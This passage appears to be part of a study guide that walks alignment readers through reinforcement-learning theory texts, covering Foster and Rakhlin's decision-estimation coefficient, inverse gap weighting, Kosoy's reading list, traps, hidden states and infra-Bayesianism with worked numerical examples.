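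Appel and Kosoy bound the regret over T episodes by about H√(S³AT). The previous bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows faster with T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, which is 40 episodes in the corridor and about 5,000 with 20 states and the same H and A. UCB-VI plans an episode in the corridor with about 4,000 multiplications, whereas Appel and Kosoy have no efficient algorithm and leave open whether a polynomial-time one can achieve √T regret.

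Readers of their paper should know chapter 7 or Foster and Rakhlin's section 6, and can skip chapter 38. The opening pages of chapter 38 are more useful for Kosoy's discussion of traps in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Chapter 1 is enough for Skalse's papers on reward learning.

### Following Kosoy's list

Kosoy puts Agarwal and colleagues' monograph first under reinforcement-learning theory in her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, with the note "work in progress", but recommends no particular chapters. The entries that follow are mostly research papers, several of them on learning without resets, starting with Jaksch and colleagues. A mirrored copy of the list omits the monograph.

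Going straight on to those papers makes sense for someone who wants to work on the agenda itself. The real world doesn't reset, so a theory of agents that act in it can't rely on starting over. An episodic benchmark also hides the problem that interests Kosoy most, because the effects of every mistake end with the episode.

For most readers, though, I think the papers should wait. Jaksch and colleagues assume a finite diameter, so their paper doesn't solve the problem of traps either. Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement-learning results are for the episodic setting. Research papers also rarely include exercises, while chapter 38 of *Bandit Algorithms*, a book already on Kosoy's list, has at least 28 and covers the main algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues at a textbook's pace. A sensible compromise is to read chapter 7, then chapter 38, and turn to the papers only to extend a result.

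### Chapters for checking proofs

Readers do not need chapters 8 and 9 to follow the results of any alignment paper discussed so far, but the chapters are useful for checking proofs about environments with too many states to list.

Chapter 8 assumes that the rewards and the probability of each next state are linear in d known features of the state and action. The bonus becomes the width of an ellipsoid, as in LinUCB. If every state–action pair has its own feature, the ellipsoid's matrix contains the visit counts, and the algorithm is almost the one in chapter 7. The main new difficulty is that there are infinitely many possible value functions, so the proof can't take a union bound over all of them. It instead applies the union bound to a finite *cover*, a set of functions such that every possible value function is close to a member. The logarithm of the cover's size grows like d². Appel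 and Kosoy state some of their estimation bounds in terms of covering numbers, so this technique is worth practising. The chapter switches between K and N for the number of episodes.

Chapter 9 generalizes the linear case through the *Bellman rank*, which roughly counts the independent ways candidate value functions can be wrong. Foster and Rakhlin cover the same topic in their section 9, so readers who plan to get that far can skip one of the two.

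*Core Readings*, a list for a Berkeley course in autumn 2021, pairs chapter 9 with chapter 5, on the limits of generalization. The first section of chapter 5, on agnostic learning of policies, is also worth reading for alignment readers. The natural method is to act at random and then judge each policy by the runs that agree with it. With four actions and ten steps, only about one run in a million agrees with any given policy. This difficulty is behind Kosoy and Pathak's objection that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an infeasible amount of data.

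### Policy optimization, imitation and control

Part 3 (chapters 11 to 14) covers methods that gradually adjust a policy's parameters to increase its reward. These methods are widely used in modern deep reinforcement learning but have little to do with the regret bounds in Kosoy's agenda. Foster and Rakhlin, who leave them out, point out that the existing guarantees require the data to already cover the relevant states. In the corridor, an agent that starts out choosing at random almost never sees a reward, so it has no signal to learn from.

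These chapters are worth reading early for anyone interested in what happens when developers train a policy on an imperfect reward. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes misspecified reward signals among the learning failures that can break alignment. Chapter 14 covers proximal policy optimization, a method that developers have often used to train language models on human feedback. Someone coming from bandits could start with chapter 12, where one of the algorithms is the Weighted-Majority update, run separately in every state.

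Chapter 15, on imitation learning, is a priority for readers interested in learning from demonstrations. It begins with behaviour cloning, where the learner treats an expert's choices as labelled data and small errors accumulate. An imitator that picks the wrong door 1% of the time gets through ten rooms about 90% of the time, but through a hundred rooms about 37% of the time. The chapter also covers maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function by assuming that the demonstrator favours better trajectories without always choosing the best one. This is close to one of the models of behaviour that Skalse and co-authors analyse, so readers of their work should read section 15.4 as well as chapter 1.

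Chapter 16 is about controlling linear systems with quadratic costs. No paper on the list needs it.

| Chapters | Pages | Reason to read | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Values, optimal policies, planning | Following |
| 2 | 10 | How much data planning needs when exploration is free | Following; proofs for checking |
| 7 | 12 | UCB-VI and its regret bound | Following; proofs for checking |
| §5.1 | 3 | Why agnostic reinforcement learning is expensive | Following Kosoy's case against realizability |
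| 15 | 12 | Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning | Following papers on learning from demonstrations |
| 8 | 12 | Linear models, covering arguments | Checking |
| 9 | 16 | Bellman rank | Checking |
| 11–14 | 36 | Policy gradients | Following work on training with learned rewards |

### Newer surveys

The draft is nearly five years old, so readers who want the best current bounds will need a more recent source. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers simulators, online and offline learning, policy optimization, robust reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback. The monograph has no chapters on the last two. But "robust" usually has a narrower meaning in robust reinforcement learning than in Kosoy's work. As Appel and Kosoy explain, most research on robust MDPs assumes that the possible distributions form a ball around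 a central model, and that the agent trains on that central model. Their agent has to learn from the uncertain environment itself.

Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results from 2018 to 2025 on how many episodes an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. He sorts them by how the data were collected, what structure the problem has and what the agent is trying to achieve. Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin survey partially observable reinforcement learning, which chapter 17 of the monograph barely touches, in *Statistical Science*, volume 40, issue 4. The same issue has an article on learning from fixed datasets by Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang, who co-wrote the monograph.

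## General decision making: Foster and Rakhlin

Foster and Rakhlin posted their text on 27 December 2023 as lecture notes from an MIT course. The September 2026 version is a rewritten monograph in nine sections. Syllabuses from before the rewrite, including one by Rakhlin (2025), refer to the old text, and much of the older advice about it uses section numbers that no longer apply.

| Topic | Lecture notes, December 2023 | Monograph, September 2026 |
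|---|---|---|
| Statistical and online learning | Part of section 1 | Section 2 |
| Multi-armed bandits | Section 2 | Section 3 |
| Contextual bandits, inverse gap weighting | Section 3 | Section 4 |
| Structured bandits, first form of the DEC | Section 4 | Section 5 |
| Reinforcement learning with few states | Section 5 | Section 6 |
| General decision making | Section 6 | Section 7 |
| Lower bounds | Part of section 6 | Section 8 |
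| Reinforcement learning with many states | Section 7 | Section 9 |

Readers who follow an old recommendation to read section 6 for the general theory will now find the UCB-VI algorithm there. The lecture notes included exercises, which the monograph lacks, so readers who want practice should keep a copy of the 2023 version.

The other three texts mostly give a separate algorithm for each kind of problem. Foster and Rakhlin look for one method that works on all of them, and for a number we can use to predict how hard a problem is.

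### Two ways optimism fails

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's medical record, and the best arm may depend on it. Foster and Rakhlin give an example where optimism does badly. Suppose there are a million types of patient, and treatment A is worth 0.5 to all of them while treatment B is worth 0. Besides the truth, the hypothesis class contains one alternative for each type, which differs only in that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 to patients of that type.

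Whenever an optimistic learner meets a new type of patient, it can't yet rule out that this type is the exception, so it tries B and loses 0.5. If a million patients arrive and all differ in type, its regret is 500,000. Bounds for supervised learning depend on the class size only through its logarithm, which is 13.8 here.

Their other example has 1,024 ordinary arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, plus ten "cheating" arms. Each cheating arm has an average reward of 0 or −1, and together the ten values encode the index of the best ordinary arm in binary. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, pulling each cheating arm 40 times reveals all ten digits with over 99% probability. These pulls add at most 800 to the regret, however many rounds there are. UCB never pulls a cheating arm, because no hypothesis gives one a positive reward. Its regret therefore grows like √(KT) for K ordinary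 arms and T rounds, which is about 10,000 after 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Thompson sampling ignores the cheating arms for the same reason.

An optimistic algorithm explores too much in the example with patients and too little in the example with arms, so any general method has to adapt its exploration to the hypothesis class.

### Inverse gap weighting by hand

*Estimation-to-Decisions* (E2D) uses an ordinary prediction method to estimate the rewards from past data, without trying to explore. A fixed rule then turns the estimates into probabilities, and the learner draws its next action from them. The rule must keep the learner's regret small whenever its estimation error is small.

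For a handful of unrelated arms, a suitable rule is *inverse gap weighting*. Call the difference between the highest estimate and an arm's own estimate the arm's gap. The learner pulls each arm with probability

p(arm) = 1 / (λ + 2γ · gap),

where γ is the exploration parameter and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the estimated rewards are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and γ is 10. The gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, so the probabilities are 1/λ, 1/(λ + 4) and 1/(λ + 6). They must sum to 1, so λ ≈ 1.464 and the probabilities are about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.13. Raising γ to 100 changes them to about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while γ = 0 makes all three equal.

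The rule comes with a guarantee that holds for any estimates and any true rewards. With K arms, the expected regret in one round is at most

K/γ + γ · (expected squared error of the estimate for the arm pulled).

The proof splits the regret into three parts.

1. **The cost of exploring if the estimates are right.** In the example this is 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.3, or about 0.077. In general it is (K − λ)/(2γ), because each arm's probability times (λ + 2γ · gap) equals 1.
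2. **Overestimating the arms the learner pulls.** For any number x, x is at most 1/(2γ) + γx²/2. This part is therefore at most 0.05 plus 5 times the expected squared error.
3. **Underestimating the best arm.** If the learner pulls the best arm with probability p, an error of x in its estimate adds px² to the expected squared error. The same kind of inequality bounds this part by 5 times the expected squared error, plus 1/(2γp) minus the arm's gap. By the definition of p, 1/(2γp) is λ/(2γ) plus the gap. The gap cancels and leaves λ/(2γ), about 0.073, whichever arm is really the best.

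The constants add up to 0.077 + 0.05 + 0.073 = 0.2. In general λ cancels too, leaving (K + 1)/(2γ), which Foster and Rakhlin round up to K/γ.

The formula also shows why the number of arms matters. An arm with a gap of *g* gets pulled with probability at most 1/(2γg), so exploring it adds at most 1/(2γ) regret per round, however large the gap is. The learner can incur this much regret on every arm except the apparent best.

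No other rule can do much better. Suppose all K estimates are equal. Any rule must give some arm a probability of 1/K or less, and an adversary can make that arm better than its estimate by Δ. The learner's regret is then at least Δ(1 − 1/K), while its expected squared error is at most Δ²/K. If Δ = (K − 1)/(2γ), the regret exceeds γ times the squared error by about K/(4γ). Foster and Rakhlin show that the smallest achievable excess is exactly (K − 1)/(4γ), and that inverse gap weighting achieves it if the learner doubles γ in the formula for the probabilities.

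### From one round to a regret bound

Adding up the guarantee over T rounds gives

regret ≤ KT/γ + γ · Est,

where Est is the total expected squared error. The best choice is γ = √(KT/Est), which makes the regret at most 2√(KT · Est). With three arms, 10,000 rounds and a total error of 10, γ is about 55 and the bound is about 1,100.

Suppose the third arm in the example really averages 1.0 and the other two estimates are right. A greedy learner would pull the first arm forever and lose 0.2 per round. Inverse gap weighting pulls the third arm 13% of the time, which adds 0.13 × 0.5², or about 0.033, to the squared error in every round. If the total squared error can't exceed 10, the estimate can stay this wrong for at most about 300 rounds.

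If the hypothesis class is finite and contains the true reward function, the averaged version of Weighted-Majority keeps Est to at most a constant times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With a million patient types, two treatments and a million rounds, the regret bound √(KT · ln(1,000,001)) is about 5,300 before constants, which raise it, compared with the optimist's regret of 500,000.

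Foster and Rakhlin call the algorithm SquareCB. Each round requires one call to the prediction method and a few arithmetic operations per arm. The open-source library Vowpal Wabbit and Meta's Pearl library include it, and Foster and Rakhlin cite deployments of the algorithm or its weighting rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia. A simpler rule, which picks an arm uniformly at random in a fixed share of rounds, also works with any prediction method. But in those rounds it tries clearly bad arms as often as promising ones, so its regret bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

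### The decision-estimation coefficient

Inverse gap weighting wouldn't help with the cheating arms, because it treats arms as unrelated. In the general version of E2D, the learner instead finds its probabilities by solving a game.

A *decision* can be an arm or a policy for a whole episode, and a *model* gives the distribution of the reward and of anything else the learner observes after each decision. The learner has a current estimate of the model, called the *reference model*. It chooses probabilities for its decisions, and an adversary then chooses which model in the class is true. The learner pays its regret but gets a refund of γ for each unit of information the decision would yield. The value of the game is the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC):

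dec(γ) = min over p, max over M, of E[ regret(M, π) − γ · H²(M(π), M̂(π)) ].

Here p is the learner's distribution over decisions, π is a decision drawn from it, M is the true model and M̂ is the reference model. The term regret(M, π) is the best average reward under M minus the average reward of π. H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different two distributions are. To get a single value for the whole class, Foster and Rakhlin take the worst reference model among all mixtures of models in the class. They call this the *offset* form.

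E2D plays the distribution that solves the game. The regret bound has the same form as before:

regret ≤ dec(γ) · T + γ · Est,

where Est now measures total squared Hellinger error. For a finite class, the earlier logarithmic bound on estimation error holds here with probability at least 1 − δ once 2 ln(1/δ) is added. For 1,000 models and 95% confidence, that is 6.9 + 6.0 = 12.9.

Computing the exact solution may be hard, but the learner can use any rule with a known bound on the value of the game. For the cheating arms, it can pull the arm it thinks is best most of the time and occasionally pull a random cheating arm. If its guess about the best arm is wrong, at least one binary digit differs, so it will detect the error from the occasional pulls.

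| Problem | dec(γ), without constants | Regret, without constants and logarithms of T |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated arms | K/γ | √(KT · Est) |
| K arms plus cheating arms | log₂K/γ | √(log₂K · T · Est) |
| Linear rewards with d features | d/γ | √(dT · Est) |
| K arms, all rewards visible after each round | 1/γ | √(T · Est) |
| MDP with S states, A actions and H steps | H³SA/γ | √(H³SAT · Est) |
| Smooth rewards over a d-dimensional space | γ^(−1/(d+1)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)), ignoring Est |

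In the first five rows, the numerator reflects how much exploration the problem requires. In the last row, the coefficient shrinks more slowly than 1/γ, so the regret grows faster than √T.

### The constrained form

The *constrained* form replaces the refund with a budget. The adversary may only choose models that the learner's decisions would barely distinguish from the reference model:

decᶜ(ε) = min over p, max over M with E[H²(M(π), M̂(π))] ≤ ε², of E[ regret(M, π) ].

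After T rounds, a learner can't reliably distinguish models whose Hellinger distance is about 1/√T, so that is the natural value of ε. The coefficient is then roughly the regret per round that the learner can't avoid.

For any γ, the constrained coefficient is at most dec(γ) + γε². With K unrelated arms, dec(γ) is about K/γ, and minimizing the bound over γ gives 2ε√K. Setting ε to 1/√T and multiplying by T gives 2√(KT), the familiar rate for bandits.

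Sometimes the constrained form gives a much better bound. Suppose there are T = 10,000 rounds and 100 million arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0.5. An extra action gives no reward, but 1% of the time it reveals which arm is best. Repeating this action until it works takes 100 tries on average and loses about 100 in reward. In problems of this kind, the offset bound can't go below order T^(3/4), which is 1,000 here, while the constrained bound has order √T, apart from logarithms.

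Foster and Rakhlin still prefer the offset form for designing algorithms because it is easier to work with and behaves the same way in most of their examples. They use the constrained form mainly to prove lower bounds.

### What the lower bounds prove

The main theorem of section 8 applies to any algorithm, including optimistic and Bayesian ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm has an average regret per round of at least

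(1/8) · (decᶜ(ε) − 6ε − 1/T), with ε = 1/(24√T),

on some model in the class.

The proof starts by running the algorithm under the reference model and recording how often it makes each decision on average over the T rounds. Foster and Rakhlin call this record the *average profile*. An algorithm's regret and the information it collects depend only on its profile. The adversary then looks for a model on which this profile does badly but which the profile's decisions barely distinguish from the reference model. The algorithm behaves almost the same way under both models, so it does badly under the adversary's model. Since the proof has to cover every profile, it leads to the same minimum over p and maximum over M as in the constrained DEC.

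The theorem is useful for rates, but its constants are poor. With 1,000 arms, rewards of 0 or 1, and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound it gives on regret is at most about 20, while √(KT) is about 3,160. The direct proof for bandits in section 8.2, which assumes normally distributed rewards, gives a lower bound of about 99.

The upper and lower bounds don't quite match. For a finite class, the upper bound uses the constrained DEC with ε about √ln(number of models) times larger, and adds a term for estimation error. That factor is 2.6 for 1,000 models and 3.7 for a million, so it is rarely a concern. The gap can be much wider when the model is hard to estimate. The total error from estimating the average rewards of K unrelated arms is about K, so the general bound is K√T instead of √(KT), about 32 times too large for 1,000 arms. In the ten-room corridor, the general bound is about six times worse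 than UCB-VI's, ignoring constants and logarithms.

UCB and UCB-VI show that specialised algorithms can avoid some of the regret that comes from estimation. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) accounts correctly for exploration and that any remaining loss comes from estimation. The DEC alone doesn't determine the best achievable regret for every model class, so how to do that remains an unsolved problem for anyone extending the theory.

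### What to read

Of the alignment papers covered so far, only Appel and Kosoy's, which adapts the DEC to robust models, requires the monograph's general theory.

| Sections | Content | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1–2.3, if needed | How online learning bounds estimation error | Following |
| 4.5–4.7 | Inverse gap weighting and SquareCB | Following; the proofs are good first practice for checking |
| 5.3–5.4 | The DEC for bandits, with worked examples | Following; the proofs in 5.4 are for checking |
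| 7.1–7.5 | General models, E2D and both forms of the DEC | Following |
| 8.1–8.4 | Lower bounds | Statement of the main theorem for following; proofs for checking and extending |
| 9, optional | Reinforcement learning with many states | Extending |

Section 5.2.3 is worth adding because it introduces the cheating arms, which section 5.4 uses as its first example. Readers can leave section 4.7.1, on prediction methods that need independent data, for later. Section 8.3 proves a preliminary lower bound that, for K arms, grows with K but not with T. Readers who want only the results, without the proofs, can go straight from 8.2 to the statement in 8.4. Section 9 is 25 pages long and opens by showing that realizability alone doesn't make reinforcement learning feasible when there are many states.

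Before starting, a reader should know what regret is and how UCB works, and have seen the Weighted-Majority proof. They also need to be comfortable with averages conditional on past data, because the learner's distribution changes every round. The inequality in the second part of the inverse gap weighting proof, which bounds a plain error using a squared one, is worth practising because many other proofs use it. Anyone who can recompute the three probabilities and explain why λ cancels is ready for section 5.3.

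### Where readers get stuck

The squared *Hellinger distance* between two distributions is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes, where p and q are an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. For coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.010, so telling them apart takes on the order of 100 flips. The largest possible value is 2, for distributions with no outcomes in common.

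Averages alone can leave out information that helps identify the best arm. In one of Foster and Rakhlin's examples, the best arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.75, while every other arm gives normally distributed rewards centered around 0.5. A single pull of the best arm identifies it, because a normally distributed reward is practically never exactly 0 or 1. The regret therefore grows with the number of arms but not like √T.

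They use the Hellinger distance instead of the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence because the latter can be infinite, which would weaken the lower bounds. The Hellinger distance also suits the upper bounds, since any method that predicts well under logarithmic loss has small Hellinger error.

The *minimax theorem* allows one to swap the order of the players in the game, so that the adversary first announces how likely each model is and the learner then chooses knowing those probabilities. The swapped game is often much easier to analyse. For instance, Thompson sampling immediately gives a bound of K/(4γ) for K arms. However, the swap proves that a good distribution exists in the original game without identifying it, so a reader can follow the bound on the DEC and still not know what E2D would play.

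The *reference model* is confusing because it has two roles. In the upper bounds, it is the learner's current estimate, which changes every round. In the lower bounds, it is a hypothetical model that defines the average profile, and it doesn't have to be true or even belong to the class. It can lie outside the class in the upper bounds too, because the standard estimation method averages models. For example, if only arm 1 gives a reward in one model and only arm 2 does in another, each arm gives a reward half the time in their even mixture, which neither model allows. The whole theory still assumes realizability, meaning that the true model belongs to the class.

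### The original papers

The DEC, its offset form and the general E2D algorithm come from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) by Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin. Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han introduced the constrained form in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023). Their lower bounds hold for average regret and allow reference models outside the class. They also removed the 2021 paper's restriction to models close to the reference.

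The monograph is the better first read. It starts with three or four arms and a prediction method, and the reader sees the same argument twice before the general definition appears in section 7. The 2021 paper begins with the general framework and omits the constrained form, which is now the standard way to state lower bounds.

Readers still need the papers to check some results. The monograph states the upper bound for the constrained DEC without proof, and the proof is in the 2023 paper. Margalit Glasgow and Rakhlin have since found a simpler algorithm with better constants. Foster and Rakhlin refer readers to the 2021 paper for details on bandits with concave rewards and several other examples.

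### What Foster and Rakhlin leave out

Foster and Rakhlin list their omissions in section 1.3. They leave out learning from a fixed dataset, imitation learning, experiments where the learner earns no reward along the way, environments that change over time, policy gradients, and reinforcement learning that starts from a large pre-trained model. They treat adversarial environments and Bayesian methods only briefly, and they don't systematically discuss the running time of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

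Computing time matters for E2D in particular. Inverse gap weighting takes very little computation with few arms, but when decisions are whole policies, solving the E2D game exactly may be infeasible, even if the regret bound is excellent.

Partial monitoring is also on the list, although the framework nearly covers it. A model can include observations beyond the reward, but the framework assumes that the learner also sees the reward. The spam filter from *Bandit Algorithms* doesn't fit because it never learns whether its guess was right. The preliminary lower bound in section 8.3 still holds when the learner can't see rewards, but the proof of the main theorem in section 8.4 requires that it can.

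## What the four texts leave out and what fills the gaps

The four texts prove most of their results for learners that can recover from mistakes, see the state they are in, and have the truth among their hypotheses. Kosoy's agenda is largely about what happens without those assumptions. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes a source for almost every gap, but most readers shouldn't work through it from top to bottom.

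### The reading list

Kosoy published the list in 2023, after many people had asked her for one, and she says she keeps it "more or less up-to-date". She hasn't read every entry from cover to cover, so readers should feel free to swap in a clearer book. The headings and the chapters she singles out are:

- **General math background**, including theoretical computer science: eight books, among them Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples* (chapters 4 to 6), Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* (1 to 4), Goldreich's *Computational Complexity* (1, 2, 5 and 10) and Mac Lane's *Categories for the Working Mathematician* (I, III, IV and VI).
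- **AI theory**: Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (Part I and chapter 21), Lattimore and Szepesvári (Parts II, III, V and VIII), Kearns and Vazirani (8), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning and Games* (mostly 7), a handbook of Markov decision processes (1 to 3) and Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.
- **Reinforcement learning theory**: Agarwal and colleagues' monograph, then research papers.
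- **Agent foundations**: *Functional Decision Theory* and *Embedded Agency*.
- **Learning-theoretic AI alignment research agenda**: robust and infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, plus other parts of Kosoy's programme.
- **Bonus materials**: *Logical Induction* and four other works.

Foster and Rakhlin's monograph is the only one of the four texts that isn't on Kosoy's list. The list instead includes the 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han that introduced the constrained decision-estimation coefficient.

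The list starts with eight mathematics books because it serves people who want to contribute to the agenda as well as those who want to understand it. Some of that mathematics is for particular projects. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy proposed topics such as string diagrams for credal sets, where category theory helps, and selection theorems from algorithmic information theory. She wanted applicants who had already proved non-trivial original theorems. Someone who wants to follow a paper, or even check its proofs, needs far less preparation.

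### Irreversible mistakes

The list has several papers on learning without resets, but they don't solve the problem of traps. Jaksch and colleagues assume a finite diameter, which rules traps out. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005) let the agent learn from a single uninterrupted run in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where it can't see the state directly. The agent approximates a reset by following a strategy that leaves it in roughly the same situation wherever it began. This works only in connected environments, so it fails when there is a cell with no exit.

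The shortest good treatment of traps is in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a five-part online sequence that Brittany Gelb wrote at CORAL, the research group where Kosoy works. The second part, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, uses losses instead of rewards and scales the discounted total to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that loses 1 in each of its first ten steps and nothing afterwards has a total loss of 1 − γ¹⁰, which is about 0.096 for a discount factor γ of 0.99 and 0.010 for 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the total loss from any fixed, finite number of mistakes approaches 0. An agent that loses 1 at every step has a total loss of 1 at every discount factor.

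A class of environments is *learnable* if there is a policy for each discount factor such that regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as the discount factor approaches 1. This condition plays the role that sublinear regret plays in the bandit texts. Gelb defines a trap as a state that keeps regret away from zero in the same limit.

Her example of an unlearnable class, which comes from Hutter, has the same form as Kosoy's pair of environments with swapped actions. In each environment, one first move leads to heaven forever and the other to hell, but which move leads where is reversed between the two. An agent that gives one environment a probability of 0.6 makes the right move for that one. Its expected loss is then 0.4, the lowest possible given its beliefs, but if it is in the other environment, its regret is 1, however patient it is.

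Gelb also proves that an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs will learn any learnable countable class, provided its prior gives every environment in the class positive probability. The exact prior then affects only how fast the agent learns.

These definitions are worth reading before any of Kosoy's papers on agents that act in the world, because the term "learnable" is hard to understand without them. The two papers on learning without resets can wait until a reader wants to extend that work. Readers who want remedies for traps can instead read *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* or Kosoy's work on delegative reinforcement learning.

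### Hidden states

Agarwal and colleagues spend two pages on partially observable problems, and the other texts hardly mention them. This gap matters for alignment because an AI system that assists someone can't directly observe what that person wants or believes.

Gelb proves that every environment is an MDP if we treat the whole history of actions and observations as the state, but this doesn't help a learner. With two actions and two possible observations, there are about a million ten-step histories. In a run without resets, no history recurs, so an algorithm that counts visits to each state never gets a second data point for any state. The diameter is also infinite, since the agent can't return to a shorter history.

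The learner needs a *state representation*, a rule that compresses the history into something that does recur. Suppose lever A pays 1 on every second pull and lever B always pays 0.4. A learner that remembers whether the last pull of A paid faces an ordinary MDP with two states. A learner that remembers only its last 100 pulls can lose track of whether A will pay next, because all 100 might have been pulls of B. Ortner and colleagues' *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* is the entry on Kosoy's list that covers learning when the right representation is unknown. Ronca and De Giacomo's *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* covers environments like the two levers, where a machine with finitely many memory states can summarise the history. Kearns and Vazirani's chapter on learning finite automata is good preparation for Ronca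 and De Giacomo's paper.

Computation is a further difficulty. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) explain in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* that earlier algorithms either made strong assumptions, such as deterministic transitions, or assumed access to a subroutine that solves a computationally hard problem. Their algorithm does neither, but it takes quasipolynomial time. A typical quasipolynomial function is n^(log₂ n), which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, compared with a million for n².

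None of the alignment papers recommended so far depends on these results. Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement-learning bounds assume that the agent sees the state. A reader who knows what a POMDP is can leave the rest until a paper depends on it. That reader should then start with the question of representations, because the POMDP algorithms are much more technical.

### Measure theory and functional analysis

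Kosoy and Pathak define a credal set as closed "with respect to the weak topology", and a small example explains most of what that phrase means. Suppose the reward can be any number from 0 to 1, and consider all distributions that never give a reward of exactly 0. Their average reward can be arbitrarily close to 0 but never 0, so there is no worst distribution and the minimum in the definition of the maximin value doesn't exist.

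Whether the set is closed depends on what it means for distributions to converge. Under total variation distance, a common choice, "always 0.001" is as far from "always 0" as two distributions can be, so the set is closed but still has no worst case. In the weak topology, "always 0.1", "always 0.01" and so on converge to "always 0", so a closed set that contains them all must also contain "always 0", and the worst case exists. With finitely many outcomes, the two definitions agree on which sets are closed.

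Kosoy and Pathak need this only for their definition. Because each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome and the reward is linear, the learner can work with average outcomes, which are points in a finite-dimensional space, and ignore the full distributions.

Measure theory is needed when an agent acts forever, because there are then uncountably many possible histories and usually each has probability zero, as any particular infinite sequence of fair coin flips does. Mathematicians instead assign probabilities to sets of histories, such as 1/4 to all sequences that start with two heads, and a theorem extends these probabilities to every set the theory needs. Functional analysis helps with recovering a credal set from its worst-case averages. If the probability of a 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each 1 is guaranteed an average of 0.3, as is an agent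 that gets the same reward for each 0, and those two averages determine the interval. The Hahn–Banach theorem, in chapter 4 of Kreyszig, is used to prove the general version.

The introductory probability chapter in *Bandit Algorithms* is enough for the notation. Chapters 4 to 6 of Durrett's fifth edition cover martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems, while chapter 4 of the fourth edition covers random walks. Martingales matter most because they handle data that a learner collects by its own choices. A reader new to the subject also needs Durrett's first chapter, on measure theory, which Kosoy doesn't single out. Durrett's chapters are for checking proofs about infinite histories or infinitely many outcomes. Anyone who starts with them before reading any alignment papers won't know which theorems to pay attention to, and may never get to the papers.

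### Agents over all computable environments

Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* is about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Kosoy lists a 2000 paper by Hutter as an alternative to the book, and Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* as a bonus. The question for alignment is whether an agent can avoid the realizability problem by considering every computable environment.

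The class of all computable environments is not learnable, because it contains both heaven-and-hell and its mirror image. AIXI, moreover, is not computable. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that the ideal predictor behind AIXI needs a device that none of its own hypotheses can contain. A world with a second AIXI agent is therefore outside the class.

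The *grain of truth problem* is to find a natural class that contains its own best learners. Kosoy and Pathak describe it as still open, despite some progress with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary machine that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

Readers can fill this gap last. They can understand both objections without reading Hutter's book, and the regret bounds in Kosoy's recent papers don't use his theory. Readers need it for the later parts of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and for research projects on algorithmic information theory.

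### Infra-Bayesianism

All four texts omit the theory from which Kosoy's papers take their hypotheses, and this is the one gap that nearly every reader should fill early. Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, and Kosoy set out the theory in their 2020 posts. They now recommend starting with Gelb's sequence instead, because the posts use obsolete notation and weren't written to teach. Ahamed and colleagues cite both the posts and Gelb's sequence.

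The first part of Gelb's sequence, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can go wrong when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from the flips so far. The real sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 31 flips, the learner puts the chance of heads at about 2/3, and the next 32 flips are all tails. Its estimate then falls to about 1/3, just before 64 heads, and keeps swinging like this without ever converging.

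In Gelb's main example, Omega, an excellent predictor, offers Bob a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of a yes. Omega asks whichever question Bob will get wrong, if there is one. Bob gains $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. He is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1), although the bet seems to be worth 5 cents if he ignores how Omega chooses. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, refuses the bet because her credal set contains every way Omega might choose the question, and her worst case from betting is a loss.

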